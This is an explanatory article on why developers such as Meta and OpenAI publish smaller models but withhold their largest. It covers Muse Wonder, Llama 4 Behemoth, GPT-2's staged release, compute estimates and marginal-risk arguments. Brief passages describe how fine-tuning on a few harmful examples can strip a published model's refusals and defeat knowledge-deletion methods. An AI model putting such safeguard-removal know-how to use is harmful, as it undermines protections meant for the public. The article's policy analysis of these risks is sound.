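# Keeping the Largest Model Closed in an Otherwise Open-Weight Family

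## What it means to keep the largest model closed

Developers of large language models usually build them in several sizes. Some publish the smaller models for anyone to download and keep the largest on their own servers, where customers can use it but not copy it. Meta did this in October 2026. On 12 October it introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes as the company's most capable models, and offered them only through its own programming interface and its coding product, Muse Code. Three days later it put a weaker model, Muse Spark Open, on public download sites. Programmers can copy Muse Spark Open onto their own machines, retrain it and run it without Meta's knowledge, but they can use Muse Wonder only through Meta's services and only while Meta sells access.

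A language model consists mostly of its parameters, also called weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model. A model has open weights if its developer has published that file for download, under any licence and with or without the training data and code. Open source is a stricter standard. Lambert (2026) points out in the newsletter article *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that Meta's acceptable-use policy for Muse Spark Open disqualifies the model as open source by the standards of open-source software.

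With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights and people use the model through an app or a programming interface (an API). After release, the developer can still monitor how customers use the model, deny some of them access, change the model or switch it off. It has no such control over weights that others have already downloaded, and it cannot recall them. Hosted access can also be very limited. When Meta launched the first Muse Spark in April 2026, it offered the API only to selected partners, an arrangement Fortune (2026) called even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals.

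A model family is a group of models of different sizes that one developer builds with shared methods and presents as one line. By mid-October 2026, the Muse family had at least three sizes. The small model, Muse Glimmer, has 30 billion parameters and runs on a user's own computer; Meta made it by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger Muse model, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and Muse Wonder is built on what Meta calls "larger, stronger base models". The flagship is the largest model in a family, and it is withheld if the developer keeps its weights private while smaller models in the family are open. Whether a flagship counts as withheld therefore depends on which models the developer includes in the family. Google gives its open models a separate name, Gemma, and sells hosted access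 to Gemini, so the open family nominally has no withheld flagship.

### Total parameters, active parameters and training compute

Which model is the largest depends on whether one counts total parameters or active parameters, which are those the model uses to process any one token (a word or piece of a word). In a dense model the two counts are the same, because every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of each layer into many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and uses a small router to pick a few of them for each token, so it has fewer active parameters than total parameters.

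Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, published a very large example, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, in August 2026. It has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion, or about 4 percent, are active for each token. Each of its 92 layers contains 512 experts. The router chooses 10 of them for each token, and one further shared expert always runs. The active share of parameters is higher than the 2 percent of experts the router chooses because every token also passes through the shared expert and the attention layers, which relate each token to the ones before it.

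The total parameter count determines what hardware can run a model, because all the parameters have to fit in memory, while the active count determines how much arithmetic each token takes. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion total parameters and 42 billion active ones. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) explains that two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold the whole model, and that their memory is fast enough because each token needs only a small part of the model. An 816-billion-parameter dense model would fit on the same two machines but run far more slowly.

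Neither count takes in how long the developer trained the model. For that, researchers use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens in the training run. The formula goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and its derivation is short. To process a token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2N operations. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much, another 4N. That makes 6N operations for each token, and D tokens make 6ND.

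Kaplan and colleagues worked with dense models, in which the total and active parameter counts are the same, so N needs no qualifier. For a mixture of experts, only the active experts should be counted, according to *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, has 400 billion total parameters and 17 billion active ones, so using the total in the formula would overstate its compute by a factor of about 24.

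Maverick came out together with a smaller model, Llama 4 Scout, and the pair makes a good test of what "larger" means. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) gives Scout 109 billion total parameters and the same 17 billion active ones. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, citing Meta's own documentation, puts the training data at about 40 trillion tokens for Scout and about 22 trillion for Maverick. For Scout the formula gives

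6 × (17 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Maverick's compute comes to about 2.2 × 10²⁴. Maverick has nearly four times as many total parameters as Scout and the same number of active parameters, but Scout used almost twice as much compute. The table also includes three other models. Behemoth is the largest Llama 4 model, which Meta announced alongside the other two but did not release. V4-Flash and V4-Pro are open-weight models from 2026. Their parameter counts come from their developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, and their token counts come from the news site The Decoder.

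| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 17 billion | ~40 trillion | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion | ~22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
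| Llama 4 Behemoth | nearly 2 trillion | 288 billion | over 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10²⁵ |

Ranking the three smallest models by compute reverses their order by total parameters. Of the two largest, Behemoth has about a quarter more total parameters than V4-Pro but took more than five times the compute. The Behemoth figure assumes that the model was trained on 30 trillion tokens, the size Meta gives for the overall Llama 4 training mixture. A forum discussion, *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models*, gives a similar estimate of 5 × 10²⁵, 30 percent above the compute of Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest dense model.

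Compute is probably the best single measure of the three, and several laws set their thresholds in it, but the formula leaves some of it out. The token counts cover only pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text, so the formula misses the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. It also misses a teacher model's compute. Meta trained Maverick partly on Behemoth's outputs, but Maverick's row includes none of Behemoth's compute. That may partly explain why Meta could present Maverick as a match for GPT-4o, and Scout only as a match for lighter models such as Gemma 3, even though Scout had the longer training. Kaplan and colleagues also dropped the computation that grows with the length of the text in front of the model, which was safe for their passages of 1,024 tokens but is less so for Scout, which Meta trained on passages of up to 256,000.

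The estimate is often much rougher for a withheld model. Anyone can count the parameters in a published file, but when the developer keeps the file and discloses neither N nor D, outsiders have to work backwards from which chips the developer used and for how long, or from the model's benchmark scores. Epoch AI gives each estimate in its database a 90 percent range, which is within a factor of 3 where the details are public and a factor of 10 where they are ambiguous. Where the estimate rests mostly on plausible guesses, the range is a factor of about 31, which is wider than the whole spread of the table above.

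### The forms that withholding takes

Muse Wonder is clearly closed because Meta has finished the model and sells access to it, but nobody outside the company can download it. A model that the developer uses only internally is also closed, since its weights stay with the developer, but other arrangements are harder to classify.

Some flagships are never released. Meta previewed Behemoth in April 2025, while it was still training, and no release followed. Meta had a working model to withhold, since by its own account Behemoth already beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics benchmarks, and it was good enough to serve as the teacher for the models Meta did publish. Meta may have abandoned Behemoth rather than decided to keep it from the public, but the effect was the same, because the public received the smaller models and only Meta could use the largest.

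A developer can also keep a model closed temporarily by delaying the release of its weights. In August 2026 Meta said that it planned to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, as Fortune (2026) reported, and it did so on 15 October; the headline of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies Muse Spark Open as that model. By then Muse Spark 1.3 was already out and Muse Wonder had been on sale for three days. Because a model's status can change in this way, any statement that it is closed needs a date. A developer that always publishes its previous best model still always has a closed flagship, though a different one each year. On 17 October Lambert noted that the French company Mistral had announced Mistral Large 4 without yet releasing its weights. Such a gap looks like ordinary scheduling if it lasts only days.

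A developer can also publish the largest model under a licence that allows research and forbids commercial use, as Mistral did with Mistral Large 2 in 2024. Under the definition above, such a model has open weights and is not being withheld. The licence limits who can make money from the model, but it will not stop someone who means to do harm with a downloaded copy, so a research-only release poses the same risk of misuse as an unrestricted one. Some licences restrict commercial use less. The one for Muse Spark Open permits it, but by Lambert's reading a company with revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta.

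Finally, the published version may lack features of the hosted one. The open Qwen3.8 model reads only text and always reasons at length before it answers, while Alibaba's hosted version, Qwen3.8-Max, also accepts images, can answer directly and has built-in tools. Qwen still calls this its first open release of a Max-class model, which is fair, because Alibaba held back features but published the 2.4 trillion parameters. Meta instead gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before publishing it, which Lambert estimates lowered its score by about one point on a widely used index of model capability. Publishing an altered version would count as withholding only if the changes weakened the model so much that it no longer performed like one of its size.

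### Two questions

A developer might keep its largest model closed to prevent misuse or to protect its income, and the Muse Spark Open release gives some support to both explanations. Meta states that it tested the model against its framework for severe risks and that the model met the thresholds for release, which suggests that a stronger model might fail them and have to stay closed. But the release's licence also has a revenue limit, and Meta sells access to the stronger model. Either motive could lead a company to publish the same weights, so that choice alone does not reveal the motive.

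The other question is whether larger models are more dangerous. There is good reason to expect that they are. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as parameters, data and compute grow, with each doubling of the parameters cutting the error by about 5 percent when data and compute are not limiting. But they compared models trained in the same way on the same kind of text, and prediction error does not directly measure the ability to help someone make a weapon. Training methods also differ between developers and change from year to year. In 2025 Meta advertised Maverick as comparable to a DeepSeek model with more than twice its active parameters. If a smaller model can match a larger one in reasoning and coding, it may also match it in the abilities that a developer would want to keep out of circulation. Closing only the largest size would then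 leave those abilities open to anyone with the smaller model's weights.

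## The safety argument for keeping the largest size closed

A developer that publishes its smaller models and withholds the flagship for safety relies on five premises:

1. Within a model family, dangerous capability rises with size.
2. The point at which that capability becomes unacceptable lies between the largest published model and the flagship.
3. Nobody can raise the published models to the flagship's level with further training, added tools or more computation at the time of use.
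4. Nobody else has published an equally capable model.
5. The developer could never recall the flagship's weights after publishing them, whereas it can monitor hosted access and end it.

A dangerous capability is an ability that could materially help someone cause severe harm, mainly through biology, chemistry or cyberattack. Under the safety argument, the developer should publish every size below the flagship and offer the flagship only through its own service, if at all.

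If a premise of the safety argument is false, that can be a reason for more openness or for less. If a rival has already published an equally capable model, keeping the flagship closed does little to protect the public. But if users can train a published model up to the flagship's level, the developer has opened too many sizes and should close more of them.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI used an early version of this argument for GPT-2, a model that could continue a prompt with paragraphs of coherent text. The company had built four sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. On 14 February 2019 it published the smallest and withheld the other three, along with the training data and training code. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the large model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, for example in fake news,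 impersonation, abusive social media posts and spam. Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, called this the first time an AI laboratory had refused to open its work in the name of safety.

OpenAI admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model. It expected its decision only to limit who would do so first and to give people more time to discuss what such systems might do. In May it began calling the plan a staged release, in which it would publish the family one size at a time and study the effects of each release before the next. The process took nine months, and Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the last step to 5 November.

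| Parameters | Weights published | Grounds OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 14 February 2019 | Researchers could experiment with a much smaller model |
| 355 million | May 2019 | Risk well below that of the largest model; many others could already train an equivalent |
| 774 million | August 2019 | Little evidence of misuse, useful applications, findings from partners |
| 1.5 billion | 5 November 2019 | Only slightly more convincing than the 774-million model; no strong evidence of misuse |

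(OpenAI's early posts count the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.)

Between releases, OpenAI gave outside researchers access to the larger sizes under legal agreements. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text written by different sizes. In results OpenAI published in November, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model 6.72 and the 1.5-billion model 6.91. The last doubling in size raised the score less than a third as much as the one before, and OpenAI cited this small gain as a reason to release the largest model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and found that it could then write consistent propaganda for each ideology.

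OpenAI also monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) reports that people there discussed misusing GPT-2, mostly after the press coverage, and that this discussion had declined by mid-May. They showed little technical understanding, and OpenAI found no sign that anyone was writing code to misuse the model. This is decent evidence about amateurs but much weaker evidence about governments and organised criminals. OpenAI could not observe those groups, though it considered them the most likely to have the means and the motive, and it knew that several governments had experimented with the model. The monitoring also could not show whether the staged release had prevented misuse or whether there had been little to prevent.

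Meanwhile, others copied the flagship. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One was Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich working alone. He writes in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that he worked about 200 hours and spent 600 to 800 euros on the project, with Google donating most of the computing. He planned to publish the weights on 1 July but dropped the plan after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University released their 1.5-billion-parameter model in August, so the public had a model of the flagship's size more than two months before OpenAI published its own. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that training it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing and that its prediction error was similar to OpenAI's on most datasets. They had also rebuilt the withheld training data, and Brown University's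 *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) put downloads of that dataset at close to 500,000 a month. By November Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy no longer worked, because motivated people could replicate the model using OpenAI's description and the smaller versions it had published.

MIT Technology Review found that some AI researchers saw the decision as a smart precaution and others saw it as a publicity stunt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group and one of the more careful critics, objected that OpenAI had published a list of risks without a rigorous assessment, and had shown the full model to journalists while refusing it to academics. EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison with responsible disclosure, in which security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the vendor has fixed it. Fake news has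 no vendor who could issue a fix, and OpenAI had set no date for publication. In the later stages, OpenAI addressed some of these complaints by bringing in academic partners and eventually publishing the full model.

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, estimated that a copy of the model would cost about $100,000 and take at least a couple of months. Howard welcomed the delay but noted that the most likely abuser, a foreign government running a disinformation campaign, could easily pay this, while small organisations that might help defend against it could not. Howard did not decide either way.

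Zhang's objection was more basic. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as chemical weapons and engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Society has to restrict destructive technologies, Zhang argued, but deceptive ones lose most of their power once everyone knows about them, as happened with Photoshop, so publicity was a better defence than secrecy for GPT-2. The 2019 dispute is a poor guide to present ones because GPT-2's risks were almost all deceptive. Developers who withhold a flagship today mostly cite biology, chemistry and cyberattack, and knowing that someone can engineer a virus does not protect anyone from it.

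### Where the danger line falls

To support the first two premises, a developer needs a test of dangerous ability on which its larger models score higher, and a score it treats as unacceptable. OpenAI had neither for GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues reasoned that performance tends to improve with size, and weighed each release on mixed evidence without a stated limit.

Even with a good test, the line between models that are safe to release and models that are not won't necessarily fall just below the flagship, because developers choose model sizes largely to suit hardware and prices. If the flagship is below the line, there is no safety reason to withhold any of the models. If a smaller model is also above the line, the developer has already published a model that is unsafe to release. If ability does not follow size at all, the developer has to test every model, and the one to withhold may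 be small.

The premise about further training is the hardest to defend. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. They argue that a developer should judge an open model by what a well-resourced group could get out of it through fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples), and should therefore set a lower limit for open models than for hosted ones. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can strip out a model's trained refusals, exposing abilities it already had. Fine-tuning can also add abilities the model lacked. Some developers try to delete dangerous knowledge after training, but Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading deletion methods.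 Leaving the knowledge out of the training data is much more durable, though a user can still supply it through a search tool.

If one competent team modifies a model and uploads the result, anyone with suitable hardware can run it without the skill to modify it themselves.

A small improvement can bring a published model up to a danger threshold. Suppose a developer trains four models, tests them for dangerous knowledge on a scale of 0 to 100, and sets the danger threshold at 60. It publishes the three models that score below 60. An outside team then trains them on specialist texts and raises each score by 8 points. Any model that originally scored 52 or higher now reaches the threshold.

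| Model | Status | Score when tested | Score after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Published | 22 | 30 |
| 30 billion | Published | 38 | 46 |
| 120 billion | Published | 54 | 62 |
| 500 billion | Withheld | 70 | – |

A published model with score s stays below the threshold T after a gain of g only if

g < T − s.

The 30-billion model has 22 points to spare and stays below the danger threshold. The 120-billion model has only 6, so a gain of 8 takes it over. It is still 8 points short of the flagship, so the third premise is true (nobody has raised a published model to the flagship's level), yet the public has a model above the threshold. The argument needs the stronger premise that nobody can raise a published model to the danger threshold. The developer in the example was right to withhold the flagship, but it should also have withheld the 120-billion model, or at least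 fine-tuned it and tested it again before publishing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for testing open models under malicious fine-tuning.

Using more computation when running the model has the same effect as further training. A user who lets the model reason for longer, or picks the best of many attempts, may gain the 8 points without changing the weights.

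### Marginal risk

Unlike the first three premises, the premise that nobody else has published an equal model depends on a comparison with what is already available. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what people can already do with closed models or older technology such as web search. For example, if an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens that is also on Wikipedia, the accuracy of the answer does not show that the model has made anyone more dangerous.

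Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing a given kind of misuse. The analyst first specifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The second and third steps are to assess the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. Only then can the analyst assess how much risk open models add. The last two steps are to judge how easily new defences could deal with the added risk, and to state the assumptions and uncertainties. The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

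They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities to be low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. This applied to the models of early 2024, and they expected such assessments to change as capabilities improved. They found considerable marginal risk, and many real victims, from sexual images of real people made without consent. Many of the image models involved were small enough to run on a phone or laptop, so withholding a flagship would not have reduced this harm, the clearest in their survey.

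If an equally capable model is already open, releasing the developer's largest model adds little risk, and withholding it mostly hurts legitimate users. Its release could still add some risk if it is cheaper to run or easier to adapt than the open model.

The main reply is that small additions accumulate. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. On the invented test above, suppose the best open model scores 50 and four developers in turn each publish a model that scores 3 points more than the last. Each developer can truthfully say its release added only 3 points, but the scores rise to 53, 56, 59 and then 62, which is over the threshold. The report proposes first setting the total level of risk that society will tolerate, and only then comparing a release with what is already available.

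A 2025 test shows how much the choice of comparison matters. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts that OpenAI assessed its open model gpt-oss-120b before release on practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, did about as well. This was reassuring by the marginal standard, because comparable open models already existed. But the results were hardly reassuring in absolute terms, since the best models on the test, some of them open, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

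Kapoor and colleagues state that their scheme cannot settle whether to release a model. It does not weigh risks against benefits, and it covers only harms that somebody has already thought of. Two years later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the added risk of open over closed weights as unclear. That uncertainty weakens confident claims on both sides and makes it more valuable to be able to reverse a decision.

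### Irreversibility and the options in between

A developer that regrets publishing a model's weights can ask websites to stop distributing them, but users can still pass their copies directly to one another. A developer can always release a closed model later, so there is a case for waiting while the risks are uncertain.

This premise is the least disputed of the five, but it applies equally to the weights of a small model and those of the flagship. It gives a reason to single out the largest size only when combined with the premises about size and the danger line.

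The safety argument also assumes that the developer controls hosted access. Kapoor and colleagues note that users have removed safeguards from closed models where the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, and that a request to find software flaws looks much the same from a defender as from an attacker. Weights can also leak. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked 12 days after its developer first offered hosted access. If the developer does not monitor its customers or secure its servers, keeping the flagship closed adds much less safety, and the consistent choice may be not to offer it at all.

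Solaiman describes release as a gradient with six levels:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the system
- gradual or staged release
- hosted access through an app or website
- access through an API
- downloadable, where the weights are available but other parts, such as the training data, may not be
- fully open, with every component published

More open release makes outside audits and research easier but misuse harder to control. A developer that withholds its flagship has chosen different levels of openness for different sizes of one family. Solaiman found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters had tended to be more open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. This pattern could reflect concern about risk, but it would also appear if only large companies could train large models and they preferred to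 keep them to themselves.

Levels of access between open and closed give the developer alternatives to withholding a model for good. Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example. Z.AI first let vetted security partners examine the model, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Staging one model by audience, rather than a family by size as with GPT-2, has the advantage that testers work on the same model that is being considered for release.

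### The cost of a closed flagship

If all the premises hold, including the stronger one about further training, the best remaining objection is that closing the flagship harms the people who would make it safer. Some research on how models work internally requires the weights. Reproducing an experiment requires a model that stays the same, and developers of hosted models regularly retire them. The smaller open models are a poor substitute because the safety argument assumes that they lack the flagship's dangerous abilities, so outside researchers couldn't use them to study the behaviour that caused the concern. A similar objection applies to defenders such as a hospital or a small software project, which may need to run a strong model on their own machines, where their data stay private and no supplier can cut them off.

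The objection about power is broader. When only the developer holds the weights, it alone decides what the model will refuse, who may use it and at what price. The *Singapore Consensus* acknowledges that some models might concentrate large amounts of power, or significantly hinder open science, if their developers kept the weights closed. Zuckerberg, in *The Future is for Everyone*, goes further and calls a "balance of power" the foundation of safety, arguing that relying on a benevolent central authority has a bad historical record. But his remedy is free or affordable access for everyone, which Meta can offer while keeping the weights, as it does with Muse Wonder. More people can then use the model, but the developer still controls it.

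Defenders of withholding can answer the research objection fairly well. A developer can give vetted outsiders access to the flagship, including its weights, without releasing it to everyone. OpenAI did something like this with four partner institutions in 2019, although Solaiman and colleagues found that each agreement took detailed negotiation and that the approach would be hard to extend to many more. Researchers who depend on a developer's goodwill may also hesitate to publish unwelcome findings. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, which would remove that pressure. The developer would no longer make that important decision, but it would still make the larger ones about price and general availability. Vetted access therefore only partly answers the objection about concentration of power.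 The answer is stronger if the closure is temporary, and Zhang urged OpenAI to commit to publishing GPT-2 by a specific date if it thought a delay necessary.

How much the loss to defenders matters depends on the type of harm. In software, a strong model can find a flaw and help to repair it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of Big Sleep, a Google system that reportedly helped to stop attackers from exploiting a flaw in 2025. Google was both the developer and the defender in that case, so the example shows that defence does not require open weights, but also that the developer benefits first when the weights are closed. In biology, the same report cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it. Defenders there also need laboratories, vaccines and stockpiles, which open weights cannot supply. The case for withholding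 the largest model is therefore stronger when the developer's concern is biological weapons than when it is cyberattacks.

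## Meta: from an open 405B model to Behemoth and Muse

On 23 July 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, the largest and most capable model in its Llama family, together with smaller models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The 405B model is dense, and Meta presented it as the first open model to rival the best closed ones. Meta was not withholding a flagship model at that point. It later trained Behemoth, which it neither published nor sold. By October 2026 it had two closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, above its best open one.

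### The case for an open flagship in 2024

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the release of the 405B model in a letter published the same day, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He used "open source" loosely, to mean models whose weights anyone can download. *Meta Spent Years Championing Open-Source AI. Muse Spark Kills That Story*, a critical 2026 article from Intelligibberish, quotes the letter's main claim, that open-source AI is "the world's best shot at harnessing this technology" for prosperity and security.

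Some of the letter's reasons were commercial. Meta had long had to build its phone apps under Apple's rules, and Zuckerberg did not want it to depend on a competitor's AI model in the same way. If many companies used and improved Llama, it could become a standard, and Meta would get better and cheaper tools. Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta could afford to give its models away because selling access to them was not its business. A company that relied on such sales would lose revenue by publishing its weights.

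Zuckerberg also argued in the letter that open models were safer because more people can inspect them, so harmful faults should be found sooner. For deliberate misuse, he proposed asking whether a model gives more help than a search engine, a version of the marginal-risk test. He argued that closed weights would give little protection against hostile states, which would probably steal them, and that wide access would let large institutions keep smaller malicious actors in check. None of these arguments depends on the size of the model, and the letter made no exception for the largest.

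But Zuckerberg had never promised to publish everything. In April 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would not open a model if its abilities changed so much that release seemed irresponsible. The letter's point about revenue also reflected Meta's business at the time. Meta has since begun to sell access to its models, and by the letter's own reasoning, an open release puts that kind of income at risk.

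### Llama 4 and the Behemoth preview

The 2024 letter predicted that Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025, but Llama 4 did not achieve this. On 5 April 2025, Meta released Scout and Maverick and previewed their teacher model, Behemoth. Behemoth was still in training and had 288 billion active parameters and nearly 2 trillion in total.

When Meta announced Behemoth, it reported scores of 95.0 percent on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 73.7 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It listed GPT-4.5 at 71.4 percent on GPQA Diamond, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 68.0 and Gemini 2.0 Pro at 64.7. All of these models were answering without long reasoning. Less than two weeks earlier, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons at length before it answers, and had reported a GPQA Diamond score of 84.0 percent.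 Even by Meta's own figures, Behemoth was about 10 points behind the leading model on science questions when it was announced.

Scout and Maverick were poorly received. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that critics accused Meta of training Llama 4 on data that contained benchmark answers. Meta denied this. Outsiders could test the two published models themselves, but they had no way to check Behemoth's scores.

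### The delay and the end of testing

In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth. According to a summary of that report, *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025), Meta had first moved the release to June and then to "fall or later" because its engineers were struggling to improve the model substantially. Senior executives blamed the team that had built Llama 4. Meta did not comment, and Nusca notes that it had never publicly committed to a date.

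In June, Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49 percent stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer. Wang headed a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, for which Meta began hiring researchers on pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

The next report came from the New York Times in July. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta Plans to Abandon Llama 4 Behemoth. But Why?* relays the Times's report that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of "poor internal performance", and that the teams working on it had stopped running tests after Meta announced the new lab. The Times also reported that the lab's leaders had discussed dropping Behemoth and building a closed model instead. The magazine writes that Meta is planning to abandon Behemoth, but it also says, less definitively, that a release is "unlikely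 anytime soon", and it treats the closed model as a possibility.

Meta responded that its position on open source had not changed. A spokesperson told reporters that the company would keep releasing leading open models, that it had never released everything it developed, and that it expected to train a mix of open and closed models. The response did not address the reports about Behemoth's performance and testing.

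On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published an essay, *Personal Superintelligence*, predicting that superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On a call with investors the same day, he said his thinking was largely unchanged but added two considerations that had little to do with safety: some models were becoming too big for most outsiders to use, and publishing them might mainly help competitors. Both considerations apply most strongly to the largest model in a family, but Meta had still opened its 405B model a year earlier.

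The last solid information about Behemoth's status comes from the July 2025 reports that Meta had trained the model, stopped testing it and not released it. Meta announced no cancellation at the time. In April 2026, Meta presented its next model in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which named Maverick as its previous model and reported that new training methods could reach Maverick's level with less than a tenth of the compute. If the savings were similar at Behemoth's scale, Meta had little reason to go back to it.

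### Why Meta shelved Behemoth

Disappointing performance is the explanation with the best evidence. Two newspapers reported it two months apart, both relying on anonymous sources inside the company. Their account fits what Meta did next, and Zuckerberg later conceded part of it on the record. In September 2026 he said of the Llama 4 launch that "we were off the trajectory that we needed to be on", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. He was speaking of the whole Llama 4 generation, not Behemoth in particular.

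SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and semiconductors, offered a technical explanation, which Analytics India Magazine summarises. In a standard model, each token can draw on every earlier token through attention. To save memory, Behemoth used chunked attention, which cuts the text into fixed blocks and lets a token draw only on earlier tokens in its own block. Suppose the blocks are 1,000 tokens long. Token 1,000 can draw on all the tokens before it, but token 1,001 starts a new block and can draw on none of them. If a chain of reasoning crosses that boundary, the model can lose track of the earlier steps. SemiAnalysis believed Meta lacked the tests that would have exposed this weakness.

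The firm also reported that Meta made two changes during the training run. It switched the method that assigns tokens to experts, which disrupted how the experts had specialised, and it moved from public data to text from its own web crawler, which it then had trouble cleaning. Meta has not confirmed this reconstruction, but it is plausible and would explain how a model could do well on short benchmark questions in April and still disappoint the engineers who were trying to turn it into a reasoning model.

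The well-documented change of leadership probably explains why work on Behemoth ended when it did. Teams stopped testing the model just after the new lab was formed, and new managers often drop their predecessors' unfinished projects. But the change cannot explain the original delay, which the Journal reported in May, before Meta had hired Wang. A better model might well have survived the reorganisation.

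Strategy is a weaker explanation. Meta's leaders may well have been discussing a closed model in July, and the next flagship was closed. But if Meta had wanted to earn money from Behemoth, it could have sold access through an API without publishing the weights. It did not, which suggests that it did not think the model was worth selling.

Cost must have mattered, but mostly for Meta's own use of the model. At two operations per active parameter, Behemoth needs about 576 billion operations per token and Maverick about 34 billion, so Behemoth takes roughly 17 times as much arithmetic to run. That is a good reason to keep Behemoth out of a free app with a very large number of users, but it does little to justify withholding the weights, because whoever downloads a model pays to run it. The 405B model, whose weights Meta did release, needs 810 billion operations per token by the same count, more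 than Behemoth.

Memory would have been the greater obstacle for outsiders. At one byte per parameter, Behemoth takes up about 2,000 gigabytes. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, so users would have needed four such servers, while the 405B model fits on one. This supports Zuckerberg's remark that some models are too big for most people to use. Some outsiders could still have used Behemoth, though, and in 2026 Alibaba published a larger model, with 2.4 trillion parameters.

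There is no evidence that Meta withheld Behemoth for safety, so it is a very weak precedent for closing the largest model to protect the public. The newspaper reports do not mention a dangerous capability. Zuckerberg's essay about being careful came after the testing had reportedly stopped, and it was about superintelligence, which nobody claimed Behemoth had reached.

### Muse Spark and its safety report

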